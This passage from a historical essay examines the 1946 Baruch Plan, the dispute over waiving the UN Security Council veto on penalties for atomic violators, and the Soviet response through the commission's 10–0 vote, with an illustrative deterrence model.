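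Baruch also argued from history. He did not want the atomic treaty to be another Kellogg–Briand Pact, the best-known renunciation of war. In that 1928 pact, most states, including Germany, Japan and Italy, gave up war as an instrument of national policy. It contained no penalties, and those three had all broken it within about a decade.

The interwar record only partly supports Baruch. The Covenant of the League of Nations required members to cut off all trade with any member that went to war in breach of its terms. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League imposed sanctions but left out oil, and Italy won. The penalty had been set in advance and Italy could not veto it, but governments still held back because they did not want a war with Italy. Hancock had identified this weakness in April, and Baruch's clauses did not remove it.

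### From Hancock's draft to Truman's approval

Hancock did much of the delegation's paperwork. He wrote eight of the first eighteen papers on the subject in the State Department's collection of official documents for 1946, *United States policy at the United Nations*. His eight begin with a note on the talk with Oppenheimer and end with a memorandum for Byrnes and a draft statement of policy. Herbert Marks, Acheson's assistant, wrote to Acheson during the same weeks. After Hancock's draft, Acheson sent Byrnes a memorandum, and Baruch then wrote directly to Truman.

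Baruch had more leverage with Truman than Acheson or the Board did. Acheson worked for Byrnes, and the Board had been consultants to Acheson's committee. Baruch was the president's own appointee, with a national reputation and the Senate's confidence, and he had already shown that he would not present a policy he disagreed with. If he had resigned in June over penalties, Truman would have had to find another negotiator days before the UNAEC met and explain the resignation to the Senate. That risk probably had some influence on Truman, whatever he thought of the argument for penalties.

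Truman approved both the penalties and the rule that no veto could block them, overriding his government's position of the year before. His memorandum to Baruch bears a file number for 7 June, a week before the speech. He seems to have shared Baruch's caution about giving up the bomb. In July he wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it.

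Wu credits Baruch with the idea of penalties and with getting it adopted, and it is fair to call the clauses his. But Hancock's note shows that at least one of Baruch's associates had been worrying about the same problem since early April.

### Outlawing war, and the service chiefs

At one stage Baruch's ambitions went well beyond atomic energy. On 24 May he wrote to seven senior officers for advice on how to control the atom and how to outlaw war itself. A trace of the second aim survived in his speech, where he recalled that the American, British and Canadian leaders who first proposed the UNAEC had recognised the abolition of war as "the final means of world salvation".

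The policy that Truman approved covered only atomic energy and left general disarmament as a hope for later. The diplomats were reluctant to go further. At the end of June, after the speech, a State Department official still advised that it was unwise to expand into enforcement for the moment, and "clearly unwise" to expand into disarmament as a whole.

The penalties were probably in part a substitute for the larger aim of abolishing war, since they would at least punish the most dangerous preparations for it. Baruch distrusted promises of peace with nothing behind them, and penalties gave him a way to enforce this one. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Hancock had identified the question of what to do about a violator seven weeks before Baruch wrote to the officers, and the delegation would have had to answer it even in a purely atomic treaty.

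General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, and Admiral Chester Nimitz, the chief of naval operations, doubted that sanctions would work or that other countries would accept them. But General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the Army Air Forces, favoured sanctions.

Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, went furthest. In his reply to Baruch, *The Chief of Staff to the Commander in Chief of the Army*, he held that only fear of punishment would make people want to comply with an atomic treaty. He called for "automatic and certain punishment" that a majority of the Security Council would have the authority to impose. He saw that this meant repealing the veto "on this one particular problem", and he expected other countries to resist. Baruch used very similar words in his speech to limit the waiver. Leahy knew of no short cut to abolishing war, and recommended educating people about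 the material advantages of peace.

Leahy wanted an agreement outlawing the use of atomic bombs except when a majority of the Council authorised it in retaliation for someone else's unlawful use. This was a much narrower scheme than Baruch's, since it would do nothing about a government that seized a plant or separated bomb material in secret. There would also have been no bombs to retaliate with once the plan that Baruch was about to present was fully in force, because the United States would have disposed of its own and the Board of Consultants had not provided for an international stockpile. The penalty would not have been automatic either, because seven governments would first have had to vote for it.

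His reliance on the bomb fit American resources. The Board had imagined that the other states would answer a violation with a conventional war, but by April the United States had discharged nearly seven million soldiers. By the end of June about 1.4 million were left in the Army, many presumably waiting to go home. Leahy did not want the country to limit its production of bombs until the Allies had ratified peace treaties with their former enemies and an inspection system had been tested and found to work.

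Still, the military was not to blame for the clauses. Wu notes that the officers' views played no part in the discussions that settled the policy. In the State Department's collection, the replies from Leahy, Nimitz and Eisenhower also come after Truman's memorandum of 7 June. Baruch had asked for their advice in good time, but the policy was decided before they replied.

### The last days before the speech

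On 12 June Baruch briefed the Senate's Special Committee on Atomic Energy, which had been working on the domestic atomic law. Truman had appointed Baruch to win over these senators, and they appeared to welcome the plan, which included the punishment clauses. The briefing does not show that they would have rejected a plan without the clauses, since Baruch did not offer them one.

Foreign governments knew much less. The same day, Evatt cabled the Australian prime minister, Ben Chifley, that "great secrecy" surrounded the American statement (*Evatt to Chifley*, 1946). Baruch had told Evatt privately that he wanted to work closely with Australia, but Evatt was still waiting to learn how much of the Lilienthal report the Americans would recommend as a practical plan. They announced the plan two days later to the commission that Evatt was about to chair.

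Truman said he had not seen the final text of the speech either, but assumed it followed the policy directive that he and Byrnes had issued, according to *Friday, June 14, 1946*, a digest of that day's *Charlotte News*.

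## Why did Acheson, Lilienthal and others think the clauses would doom the plan?

By November 1946, Dean Acheson thought the emphasis on enforcement had trapped Baruch and his staff in a "cul-de-sac". Acheson had opposed the punishment clauses in May and lost, and Baruch had since defended them for nearly five months without getting Soviet agreement. On 2 November, Acheson spent three hours explaining his views on atomic energy to John Ross, an adviser to the American delegation at the UN General Assembly, who recorded his reasons in *Memorandum of Conversation, by Mr. John C. Ross* (1946).

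Acheson and the other critics thought the clauses would not deter a great power, and that the United States would lose the treaty by demanding them. Ineffective clauses alone would not have doomed the plan, since governments sign many treaties that contain them.

### Who would fight a great power?

Baruch had asked for penalties as immediate and certain as possible. Acheson argued that no sanction was automatic. There was no marshal or sheriff to enforce a treaty, so after any violation some government would have to decide to act and accept the consequences.

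Acheson said the possible aggressor "in everybody's mind in the United States" was the Soviet Union, not a small power. If the Soviets broke the treaty, he expected the world to divide almost at once, with Eastern Europe, India and probably China on the Soviet side, and Britain, Canada, Western Europe and probably Latin America on the American side. The blocs would be roughly equal, so enforcing the treaty would mean war between them, a prospect the United States already faced without a treaty. He therefore considered talk of enforcement "paper talk" and thought the outcome depended on whether governments would act.

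Some of this was guesswork. The Chinese government that held a permanent seat in 1946 was friendly to Washington, and Acheson gave Ross no reason for putting India on Moscow's side. But the argument holds for any violator strong enough to inflict heavy losses on the countries punishing it, whatever the exact line-up. Acheson also doubted the support of countries on his own side. He suspected that Baruch lacked the ten UNAEC votes he was counting on, and he had definite information that the British disagreed with Baruch's position. A government that would not vote with Baruch seems unlikely to have gone to war to enforce his clauses.

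The columnist Walter Lippmann had made a similar argument on 20 June, six days after Baruch's speech. He wrote that once the Soviet Union had ratified a treaty, it could not veto the Authority's daily work, because the treaty would already have authorised it. But he thought no treaty could solve the problem of a great power that secretly broke it. He compared the Charter with the US Constitution, which does not say what to do if a state secedes. In both cases, he argued, the only remedy was war, which no veto could prevent. He concluded that Baruch was wrong to think the Charter protected violators.

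Lippmann also thought the waiver was dangerous for the United States, because other countries could use it to vote Americans into a war without their consent. He doubted that the Senate could bind a future Congress to fight. The New York Times replied the next day that a treaty had to guarantee the world against an atomic ambush, and that the control agency must have "authority beyond any veto power". This did not really answer Lippmann's question of who would do the fighting.

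Even supporters of the waiver ran into the same difficulty. In *The United Nations and the Bomb*, a University of Chicago radio discussion that June, Finletter, Shils and Urey (1946) considered the case of an illegal bomb factory in St Louis or Moscow. Thomas Finletter, a lawyer who had worked in the State Department, first insisted that the scheme was nonsense unless the veto was abolished. The chemist Harold Urey then asked what would happen if the offending country put its army in the way. Finletter agreed that the UN would have to fight through the American forces or the Red Army to reach the factory. Edward Shils, a sociologist, remarked that abolishing the veto to avoid war would then have caused one.

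Urey did not think atomic bombs would help enforce the plan, because using them against a violator's cities would unite its people against the UN. He compared it to policing Chicago with sixteen-inch guns. Finletter proposed punishing individuals, as Baruch had suggested when he cited Nuremberg, and disarming the great powers so that no army could protect a guilty official from the police. He thought Baruch was proposing something close to a limited world government.

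Acheson asked Ross to suppose that the powers had cut their armaments to the level needed to keep the peace. They would still have their industries and their allies, and he expected the same two blocs to form after a violation. He also rejected the comparison with ordinary crime. A government could readily punish individuals who broke the rules on opium, he argued, but the violators of an atomic treaty would be states, which could hardly be expected to police themselves. In his introduction to *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), Frederick Dunn gave some evidence for this from the international inspection of narcotics. Inspectors had uncovered a number of violations, but the system scarcely worked when national authorities condoned the trade.

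Baruch's supporters could reply that war is not the only punishment. Acheson went from saying that no sanction is automatic to saying that enforcement means war, and skipped the measures in between. A draft treaty issued by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 17 June included one that was nearly automatic. While the control commission investigated a suspected state, every other signatory would suspend all atomic dealings with it, including the transport of materials. This did not require a Security Council vote, and the draft did not change the veto. The suspension would have hurt a country that depended on imported uranium or fuel, but would have done little to a government that had already seized what it needed.

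Acheson told Ross that the United States "obviously must set up an enforcement system" but should not rely on it too heavily. His disagreement with Baruch was therefore narrower than the phrase "paper talk" suggests. Both men wanted some provision for enforcement, but Acheson thought Baruch's version was not worth a fight over the veto.

### An accusation and a threat

In his memoir, *Present at the Creation* (1969), Acheson argued that the Soviet government could see the promise of swift and sure punishment only as an attempt to turn the UN into an alliance supporting an American threat of war. Only the United States could punish the Soviet Union swiftly, so a rule that applied to every state would in practice authorise an American attack on the Soviet Union.

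Lilienthal had worried about Soviet suspicions before the clauses existed. He wrote in his journal in March 1946 that the news of Baruch's appointment had made him feel sick. He wanted a younger, less vain negotiator whom the Russians would not suspect of merely trying to put them in a hole. The entry is evidence of his distrust of Baruch more than of a worked-out case against penalties, but it fits the position he took in May.

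Losing the veto would have exposed the Soviet Union far more than the United States, which had friendly majorities on its side. Baruch's side could fairly say that it was asking the Soviet Union to accept only what the United States would accept too, since the clauses applied equally to all five permanent members and only the United States had bombs to misuse in 1946. But Wu describes a strong belief in Washington that violations would come from the Soviet Union or one of its allies, and that the Soviet Union would use its veto to escape the consequences. A Soviet official would therefore have been right to read the clauses as an accusation.

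Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official who wrote a history of the postwar arms talks, argued in a passage Wu quotes that waiving the veto "ran counter to the basic concept of the continued unity of the great powers". He thought it therefore suggested to Moscow that the Americans had decided to attack the basis of the whole postwar settlement. Baruch tried to ease this concern by repeating that the exception applied only to atomic energy, though his speech had left that limit in some doubt.

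This objection has a limit, because any serious control of atomic energy would have implied distrust. The Authority was to own mines and run plants on Soviet territory, with foreigners on the staff. A government that resented the suggestion that it might cheat would have resented the inspectors too. The Board had hoped to make them less offensive by giving them useful work. Acheson told Ross that foreign nationals would be in the plants "not as aliens but as operators" and would notice any diversion of material in the course of their jobs. A threat of punishment could not be made less offensive in this way.

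Acheson wanted to avoid offending the Soviet government, but he did not trust it. He told Ross that the Russians were using the UN for their own purposes and did not share its fundamental spirit. He argued that coercion works only against a few. An organisation or a government needs about 95 per cent of its people to accept it, he said, and fails when 20 per cent refuse, as the British had found in Ireland, Palestine and India. He thought the United States could either keep trying patiently to draw the Soviet Union into an accommodation or plan to "lick the hell out of them in 10 or 15 years". He favoured the first policy and wanted to be ready for the second. Baruch's clauses would have been of little use to him under either.

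### Arguing about the veto instead of the atom

Another group of critics thought the quarrel over the veto was taking up time the negotiators needed to discuss control of atomic energy. Doyle (1946), in *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle*, advised Acheson in late June that the most important thing "by far" was to hold the talks strictly to exploring the problem of control. He wanted the delegates to work out what an international authority would do before they took up enforcement.

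Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce and a former vice-president, put the point more strongly in a long letter to Truman on 23 July. Newspapers printed the letter in September, and Papers Past's *Wallace Again* reported his advice to drop the veto question because it was "irrelevant and should never have been raised". Wallace thought the most important question was when the United States would give up its bombs and its knowledge, and what other countries would have to do first. He thought the talks were heading for deadlock on this point. Bechhoefer later gave him some support, describing the timing of American disarmament as "perhaps the most fundamental divergence" between the Soviet and Western positions.

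Truman demanded Wallace's resignation on 20 September, after the row over his views on Russia. Wallace and Baruch then met to discuss what Wallace's letter had said about the atomic plan, but failed to agree. According to the editors' notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*, Baruch told a press conference on 2 October that Wallace's account was either "misinformation or complete distortion". Wallace answered that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" stance had created the impasse. Wallace's argument that the veto was irrelevant had a weakness, because if he was right, the Soviet Union could have conceded it without losing anything. The veto may have been irrelevant to stopping a determined violator, but it plainly affected whether Moscow would sign.

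Bechhoefer makes a better criticism, that Baruch let the Soviet Union oppose the American plan "for the wrong reason". Soviet diplomats could defend the Charter, which the Americans had helped to write, and appeal to a principle that other countries had also accepted, without first explaining whether they would let foreigners own uranium mines in the Urals or inspect a Soviet plant. If the Americans had left the veto alone, the Soviets would have had to base any refusal on those questions. Either the two sides would have found something to negotiate, or the world would have seen more clearly what Moscow was refusing.

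Bechhoefer gave an example from 1947, when the Soviet Union proposed that the control body take some decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". The Americans could have asked which cases these were, which would have moved the discussion from the veto to the powers of the control body, a much less politically sensitive subject. Wu blames the missed chance on Baruch's insistence on his original proposal, although Baruch had resigned in January 1947 and his successors must share the blame.

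The negotiators could have settled the Authority's powers before taking up enforcement without giving away anything that depended on it, because the American plan was to take effect in stages and the United States would keep its bombs until late in the process. There was still a reasonable case for raising enforcement at the start. The Senate would eventually want an answer on it, and if the negotiators split over punishment after a year designing the Authority, that year would be wasted.

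Acheson wanted to begin with the fundamentals of international control, which he thought difficult enough. He had said in a speech that autumn that you do not solve a difficult problem by turning to an insoluble one. Franklin Lindsay, a member of Baruch's staff, noted on 8 November that Acheson "fully agreed" there was no advantage in starting with easy subjects.

By then Baruch's own delegation was looking for an alternative to the clauses. Acheson told Ross that Herbert Bayard Swope was "sick of it" and wanted to get away from both sanctions and the veto. This account is second-hand, and Acheson was not a neutral witness. But he also said the staff were trying to substitute an interpretation of Article 51 that would give states an obligation, as well as a right, to defend one another. He thought Ferdinand Eberstadt probably held this view. It would have avoided the Council vote, but Acheson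 did not consider the idea very important because, as he had already explained, a promise to fight would not determine whether governments fought.

### A year's warning or three months

Lilienthal and Acheson had defended the Board's plan in May as a warning device. A warning was useful because other states could then stop trading with the violator, start their own bomb programmes in the plants on their territory, or go to war. How much they could do depended on whether they had a year, as the Board expected, or only three months, as Baruch feared.

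Dunn gave a still shorter estimate in *The Absolute Weapon*, where he argued that atomic weapons had cut the period between an aggressor's first visible intentions and a full attack "almost to zero". He was thinking of a country that already had bombs, whereas the Board was planning for a world in which nobody had any and a violator would first have to make them.

Acheson's talk with Ross suggests another reason the estimate could vary. He thought inspectors who only visited national plants would notice nothing wrong until the last stages of production, which went extremely fast, and by then it would be too late. In his view, an international body had to operate the mines, produce the fissionable material and control its use, and doing only one or two of these was "simply worthless". The year's warning therefore depended on the Authority's ownership. If the negotiators weakened the Authority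 to get an agreement, the warning would shrink, whatever they decided about the veto.

Baruch had defended the waiver on grounds of speed, but Dunn's argument suggests that removing the veto would not make the response fast enough. Dunn wrote that a country under threat of atomic attack has little chance of saving its cities if it has to wait for an international agency to decide on countermeasures. That is true even if the agency decides by majority vote. Bernard Brodie, who edited the volume, argued that a country first needed to be able to retaliate in kind after an attack. The fear of retaliation would then deter an aggressor without the Council having to meet.

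Once the American plan was fully in effect, nobody would have bombs, so retaliation in kind, including Admiral Leahy's version, could not have enforced it. The remaining threats were an embargo, a conventional war and a race to rearm. The United States had sent most of its army home and could not easily have prepared for a conventional war in three months, Baruch's lower figure. If that figure was right, the Americans needed forces ready to fight more than they needed a different voting rule.

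Baruch's strongest point was legal. He wanted to deny violators any legal protection, and his critics were too quick to say that they already had none. Lippmann was right that a veto could not stop governments from going to war, but states that bombed a seized plant after a Soviet veto would probably have been breaking the Charter, and no country would have been obliged to join an embargo. A binding Council decision would have removed both difficulties. How much that would have mattered depends on whether any governments would have acted only with the Council's authority.

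### When would a waiver have made a difference?

A small model makes this question easier to answer. Let *d* be the probability that others detect a violation, *p* the probability that they punish it once they have detected it, *L* the loss that the punishment inflicts, and *G* what the violator gains from cheating. A government that weighs only these things will comply if

*d* × *p* × *L* > *G*.

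Punishment also hurts the states that impose it. A state will punish a violator only if its gain from doing so, *B*, exceeds its loss, *C*. A Council decision can reduce that loss to a smaller amount, *C′*, by providing legal justification and obliging competitors to join an embargo when they might otherwise take over the lost trade. Waiving the veto therefore changes what a state does only when *B* lies between *C′* and *C*. If *B* is below that range, the state will not punish even with the Council's approval, and if *B* is above it, the state will punish despite a veto.

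The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Possible enforcer | *B* | *C*, no Council decision | *C′*, Council decision | What the waiver changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading partner considering an embargo | 10 | 12 | 8 | It joins the embargo |
| Great power considering war over a distant threat | 100 | 300 | 270 | Nothing: it stays out |
| Great power that thinks its survival is at stake | 400 | 300 | 270 | Nothing: it fights anyway |

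Acheson and Lippmann were writing about war, where the losses are so great that legal authority makes little difference. Dunn thought much the same about alliances. He wrote that a nation with no interest in the outcome of a war would not risk its survival to keep a promise, though it might keep one if the risk of losing was small. The waiver matters more for the embargo, and Baruch would have had a better argument if he had said more about trade and less about the speed of the bomb.

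Suppose a violator loses 5 units a month under an embargo, and the other states lift the embargo once it has a bomb. With twelve months' warning, *L* is 60. Suppose also that the gain from cheating is 30 and the probability of detection is 0.9. Without a binding Council decision, perhaps enough countries join to make *p* equal to 0.4. The expected loss is then 0.9 × 0.4 × 60, or 21.6, which is less than the gain, so the government cheats. If the Council can act under a waiver and *p* rises to 0.7, the expected loss is 37.8 and the government complies.

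That effect is real, but it depends on the violator keeping its promise not to veto. If there is an even chance that it votes no anyway and the embargo becomes voluntary again, *p* averages 0.55, the expected loss is 29.7, and cheating again brings a small expected net gain.

Baruch's pessimism about warning time weakens his case for the waiver, at least if the punishment is an embargo. If the violator needs only three months to make a bomb, it loses 15 units from the embargo instead of 60. Even if the embargo were certain, the violator's expected loss would be only 13.5, far below the gain of 30. The other states would have to threaten something much worse, probably war, and the waiver has little effect on whether they go to war.

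The Board had been working on other parts of the inequality. It tried to raise *d*, the chance of discovery, by putting mines and plants under the Authority. If that chance is only 0.3, the expected loss is 12.6 even with the waiver, well below the gain of 30. The Board also tried to reduce *G* by spreading the plants among rival nations, because a country gains less from seizing a plant if its rivals can quickly do the same. If *G* fell from 30 to 20, the voluntary embargo, with its expected loss of 21.6, would be enough without the waiver. But *G* might rise instead. Dunn pointed out that the more states kept an agreement to give up atomic weapons, the more a cheater would gain. If the gain were 50, even an embargo under the waiver would fail to deter.

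The model so far covers only what happens once a treaty exists, but the critics mainly feared that the clauses would prevent one. Suppose, again only for illustration, that without the waiver the Soviet Union has a 20 per cent chance of signing and, if it signs, a 50 per cent chance of complying. With the waiver, those chances are 5 per cent and 80 per cent. The waiver then lowers the chance of a treaty that holds from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, and the chance of one that fails from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

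On these numbers, the United States should drop the waiver if the benefit of a successful treaty is more than one and a half times the harm of a broken one, both compared with having no treaty. Baruch thought a broken treaty would be a catastrophe, because the country would have given up its bombs in exchange for a promise. Acheson told Ross that if a treaty would help even a little, the United States should have one, as long as it did not deceive the public about what enforcement could do. The harm of a broken treaty would also have grown over time. In the early stages the United States would still have had its bombs, and a Soviet violation would have done it little harm. The waiver would have become valuable only near the end, when the United States was due to give up its bombs, but Baruch insisted on it before the plan could start.

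## How did the Soviet Union answer, and was the veto demand what sank the plan?

The Soviet Union gave up only part of its position on the veto during 1946. In July Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, refused to accept any atomic control body independent of the Security Council. By the end of December he had agreed that such a body could take some decisions by majority vote, and Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, had said that no veto could stop its inspectors. Both men still insisted on a veto over punishment, the issue that mattered most to Baruch.

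### Gromyko's defence of unanimity

Gromyko answered Baruch on 19 June 1946 with a rival plan. Every country that signed his draft treaty would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and, within three months, to destroy any it had. Only the United States had any at the time. The signatories would also pass domestic laws to punish violators. The draft provided for no international penalties and no inspectors to check compliance.

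He also rejected the waiver. The New Zealand newspaper *Press*, in *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946), reported his view that the veto "should be retained in any circumstances" and that efforts to undermine the Council's unanimity were against the interests of the United Nations. The Chinese and Mexican delegates praised the American plan and opposed the veto.

Soviet diplomats preferred to call the veto the "principle of unanimity". They argued that the great powers had agreed to keep the peace together, so the Council should use its powers only when all five supported the decision. If four of them could order action against the fifth, the Council would become an alliance of four. This is a reasonable argument against letting the Council vote for war on a great power, as Acheson also saw, but it is weaker against an embargo or a mere finding that a government had seized a plant.

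At first Gromyko objected to more than a change in the Council's voting rule. On 11 July Evatt presented a UNAEC subcommittee with his own scheme, which left the Charter unchanged. Gromyko replied, in what the Australian Delegation to the United Nations (1946) called "a deliberate statement", that the Soviet Union would not accept an autonomous atomic body in any circumstance and that sanctions could not be divided between such a body and the Council.

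Gromyko's refusal is important evidence about how much Baruch's clause mattered, because the control body in Evatt's scheme would have left the Council's veto untouched. In a report the Australian delegation cabled home the next day, Evatt endorsed Baruch's statement on the veto but did not read it as a demand to change how the Council voted on sanctions.

At the end of July he told a private meeting of the UNAEC's control committee that other delegates had misread his plan. They thought he wanted each country to punish its own violators, but he expected the Security Council to act too, and to impose sanctions if necessary. According to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy*, he also thought that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. Under his plan, as under the Charter, a permanent member could have blocked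 any penalty against itself or a friend.

### Molotov's concession

Some people on the Soviet side thought this position was a mistake. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and to Lavrentii Beria, who ran the Soviet bomb project. He thought the Soviet position was weak because the country appeared to oppose verification altogether, and he wanted a more active policy in place of "passive defense". The historian David Holloway describes the letter in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a Wilson Center essay on cables from Stalin's personal files.

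The cables show how Soviet policy changed that autumn. On 27 October, Molotov (1946), in *Cable Nos. 97-98, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]*, asked Stalin to approve proposals for a General Assembly speech on the veto, the atomic bomb and disarmament. ("Druzhkov" was a cover name for Stalin.) They called for a ban on atomic weapons as a first step in general disarmament but did not mention inspection. Molotov gave the speech two days later, and the Americans attacked the omission. On 7 November he asked Stalin to add a system of permanent international control under the Security Council.

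Stalin agreed on 9 November, in *Incoming Cable No. 2030, Druzhkov [Stalin] to Cde. Molotov*. He wanted permanent control of the atomic ban but only temporary control of other disarmament, because once countries had reduced their forces, further inspection was "not to our advantage". He also approved a proposal of Molotov's about the veto but did not repeat its terms, so we cannot tell from his reply what he was willing to give up. He wrote that instructions on when to use the veto were for internal use, and that in speeches Soviet diplomats should stress "that we have never misused the right". The reply does show that he reviewed policy on the veto himself and worried about how it looked.

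Molotov announced the concession on 4 December, in the Assembly's political committee. He said that the principle of unanimity had "no relevance to the work of control", that a state with a veto could not use it to prevent inspection, and that any attempt to obstruct the inspectors would violate the Council's decision. But the great powers would have to agree unanimously on the rules for the control commissions, and Papers Past reported that he kept the veto for the Council's discussions on setting up the system.

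Presumably he reasoned that a permanent member could use its veto only once, before the system existed. After all five powers had voted for it, none of them could abolish it alone, because repeal would also need all five votes. This was a real concession, and Sir Hartley Shawcross, the British delegate, welcomed it as important. Paul Hasluck of Australia said it opened the way for immediate action.

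Molotov's scheme offered the other powers a better chance of discovering a violation, but no better chance of punishing a great power for one. Suppose inspectors asked to enter a Soviet refinery and the manager turned them away. The Soviet Union could not veto the visit. If the government backed the manager, it would be defying the Security Council, and every other member could say so. But it could still veto an embargo proposed in response.

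Within days Andrei Vyshinsky, Molotov's deputy, made the offer look smaller. At a subcommittee meeting that Molotov missed, described in an Australian delegation cable of 8 December, Vyshinsky seemed to have instructions to concede nothing. He argued that the control commissions would be subsidiary organs of the Security Council, which would write their rules and could give them directions. A permanent member could then have vetoed a rule allowing surprise visits, for example, limiting inspectors to the visits that the remaining rules allowed.

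Shawcross tried to reconcile the two sides with a draft that used the Soviet phrase "within the framework of the Security Council" but had the commissions act independently of the Council. The Australians still thought the phrase dangerous. On 14 December the Assembly unanimously adopted a disarmament resolution that kept the phrase and added that the control organs would take their powers from the treaties that created them. Each side could find its own position in that text. The Australian delegation complained that month that its allies were increasingly ready to accept "ambiguous and plausible compromises".

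### The clause on the wilful violator

On 5 December, the day after Molotov's concession, Baruch put his own findings and recommendations before the UNAEC rather than seek a compromise of this kind, and he pressed for a vote by the end of the year. Gromyko asked for more time to study Baruch's proposals, and on 17 December he stopped taking part in the debate.

The other delegations went on without him. By 27 December they had agreed on the draft except for two passages about the veto, which they left for the full commission to decide. Mexico had proposed the first, which made the great powers' unanimity rule irrelevant to the control agency's work and denied every government a veto over inspection. It came close to what Molotov had said on 4 December. The Americans cared more about the second, which dealt with punishment.

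In the version the UN Atomic Energy Commission finally adopted, the second passage would apply only after the treaty had defined certain violations as international crimes and set the penalties for them. From then on, there would be "no legal right, by 'veto' or otherwise", to protect "a wilful violator" from the consequences. The commission added that the penalties would be ineffective if a state that had voluntarily signed the treaty could veto them.

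This text was more carefully worded than Baruch's speech in June. It tied the loss of the veto to penalties fixed in advance, on which Baruch's best legal argument for the waiver depended, and the word "wilful" excluded accidents and honest mistakes. The commission was also more cautious about self-defence than the American delegation had been in July. It said a violation might be grave enough to give rise to the right of self-defence under Article 51, but did not try to redefine an armed attack. But it didn't explain how the Council could act despite Article 27 if a permanent member voted no.

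Several delegations tried to make the clause easier for Moscow to accept. Peter Kihss, who covered the talks for the New York Herald Tribune, wrote that they looked for wording that would have the same effect without using the word "veto" (Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The working committee's chairman recorded in his covering letter that there was no agreement on the words "by veto or otherwise". But even without those four words, the sentence would have denied a violator any legal right to protection, including the veto. Gromyko saw this and said he objected to the substance of the proposal as well as its wording.

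### Ten votes to none

The UNAEC met on 30 December to vote. Gromyko spoke first, in English instead of his usual Russian. He said the proposals contradicted the Charter and undermined the Security Council by removing the unanimity requirement from its decisions on sanctions. Baruch had said the previous Friday that only would-be violators wanted a veto, and Gromyko called such statements "light-minded".

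The Australian delegation reported that he also criticised the draft for not placing atomic control under the Security Council and for not making a ban on atomic weapons the first step. He wanted the UNAEC to put the draft aside and go through Baruch's proposals of 5 December item by item. The Australians replied that this would throw away the last two weeks' work and, by implication, the last six months' as well.

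Sir Alexander Cadogan of Britain regretted that the Soviet Union opposed even the principle of denying violators a veto, and he supported the draft. General Andrew McNaughton of Canada thought the clauses represented as much agreement as anyone could get. The Dutch delegate suggested a separate vote on the veto passages but did not press the idea. Such a vote might have shown whether Gromyko would accept the rest. Australia suggested that the draft's two opponents abstain and say which passages they disliked. After lunch, Oskar Lange of Poland announced that his country would abstain because some passages lacked the agreement of the five great powers.

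The commission then adopted the report in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. No member could have vetoed the Baruch Plan at that stage, because the UNAEC's rules let a simple majority decide everything. The report went to the Security Council the next day.

The best contemporary evidence that the clause sank the plan is Kihss's statement that the veto over punishments was "the only major item of divergence", but this evidence is weakened because the Soviet Union had not negotiated the rest of the text. Its representative told the working committee on 27 December that he was taking no part in the discussion of the draft, so the agreement on everything else was among the other delegations. Even Poland said that accepting parts of the draft did not commit it to the whole. Gromyko abstained about three hours after asking the commission to start again,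 so his abstention was hardly an endorsement of the remaining clauses.

The draft also postponed a major dispute. The commission found that the control agency did not have to own mines or ore still in the ground. It expected the agency to manage the plants that made bomb material, but left most of the details about powers and ownership undecided. The draft was easier to agree on because it was general, and the veto clause was one of its few specific demands on the Soviet Union.

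Baruch got the ten votes that Acheson had doubted he could count on, including Britain's. The British may have had private doubts, as Acheson had heard, but there is little sign that these weakened the American position on the day of the vote. Later British reservations concerned other matters. In June 1947 the Australian Delegation to the United Nations (1947) reported that Britain, and to some extent Canada and France, doubted whether the very wide powers the Americans wanted for the agency were justified or practicable. The U.S. State Department's *The Department of State to the British Embassy* (1948) shows that a year later the two governments disagreed over tactics in the Assembly, with American officials wondering why Britain would not sponsor a resolution approving the UNAEC's reports.

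### "In appropriate cases"

In his speech on 30 December, Gromyko also repeated part of Molotov's concession. He called it "indisputable" that the control organs should act under their own rules, which should allow decisions "by majority in appropriate cases". His position had changed considerably since July, when he rejected any autonomous body.

Gromyko did not say which cases were appropriate. They might have covered only routine questions, such as which mine to visit next, or also findings that a government had broken the treaty, which would have been far more useful. An official majority finding of that kind would have made it harder for the accused state to deny the facts and easier for other governments to justify their own embargoes. But if the Council was to write the control body's rules, as Vyshinsky had argued, the Soviet Union could have vetoed any list of cases it disliked.

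Baruch did not ask, and he moved to adopt the report that day. He had only hours to consider the offer and a deadline the next day, and he resigned less than a week later. Other people were representing the United States by the time Soviet diplomats used the same formula again in 1947, so Baruch could not have turned it down then, despite what Wu implies.

The Security Council took up the UNAEC's report early in 1947. At a meeting on 25 February, a delegate quoted Gromyko's view that violators should not go unpunished, and argued that punishment therefore could not depend on the will of one permanent member (UN Security Council's *112th meeting* (1947)). Gromyko's position was consistent only if the violator was neither a permanent member nor a friend of one. On 5 March, Gromyko said that giving the control agency such broad powers was incompatible with the sovereignty of states. The Council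 asked the UNAEC for a second report that month, without approving or rejecting the first.

In June 1947 Gromyko presented more detailed proposals. An international commission would inspect mines and plants periodically, and could investigate if it suspected a violation, but governments would keep them. The commission would send its recommendations about violators to the Security Council. The Soviet Union had now accepted regular inspection and some majority voting, but it had not accepted the Authority's ownership or management of dangerous plants, which was the main idea of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. Even if the Americans had dropped the demand to waive the veto that summer, they would still have had to give up that idea to get Soviet agreement.

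### The veto of June 1948

The Soviet Union vetoed the plan only after the talks had failed. In May 1948 the UNAEC sent the Council its third report, in which the majority recommended suspending the commission's work. The Americans then asked the Council to approve the recommendations of all three reports, including the clause on the wilful violator.

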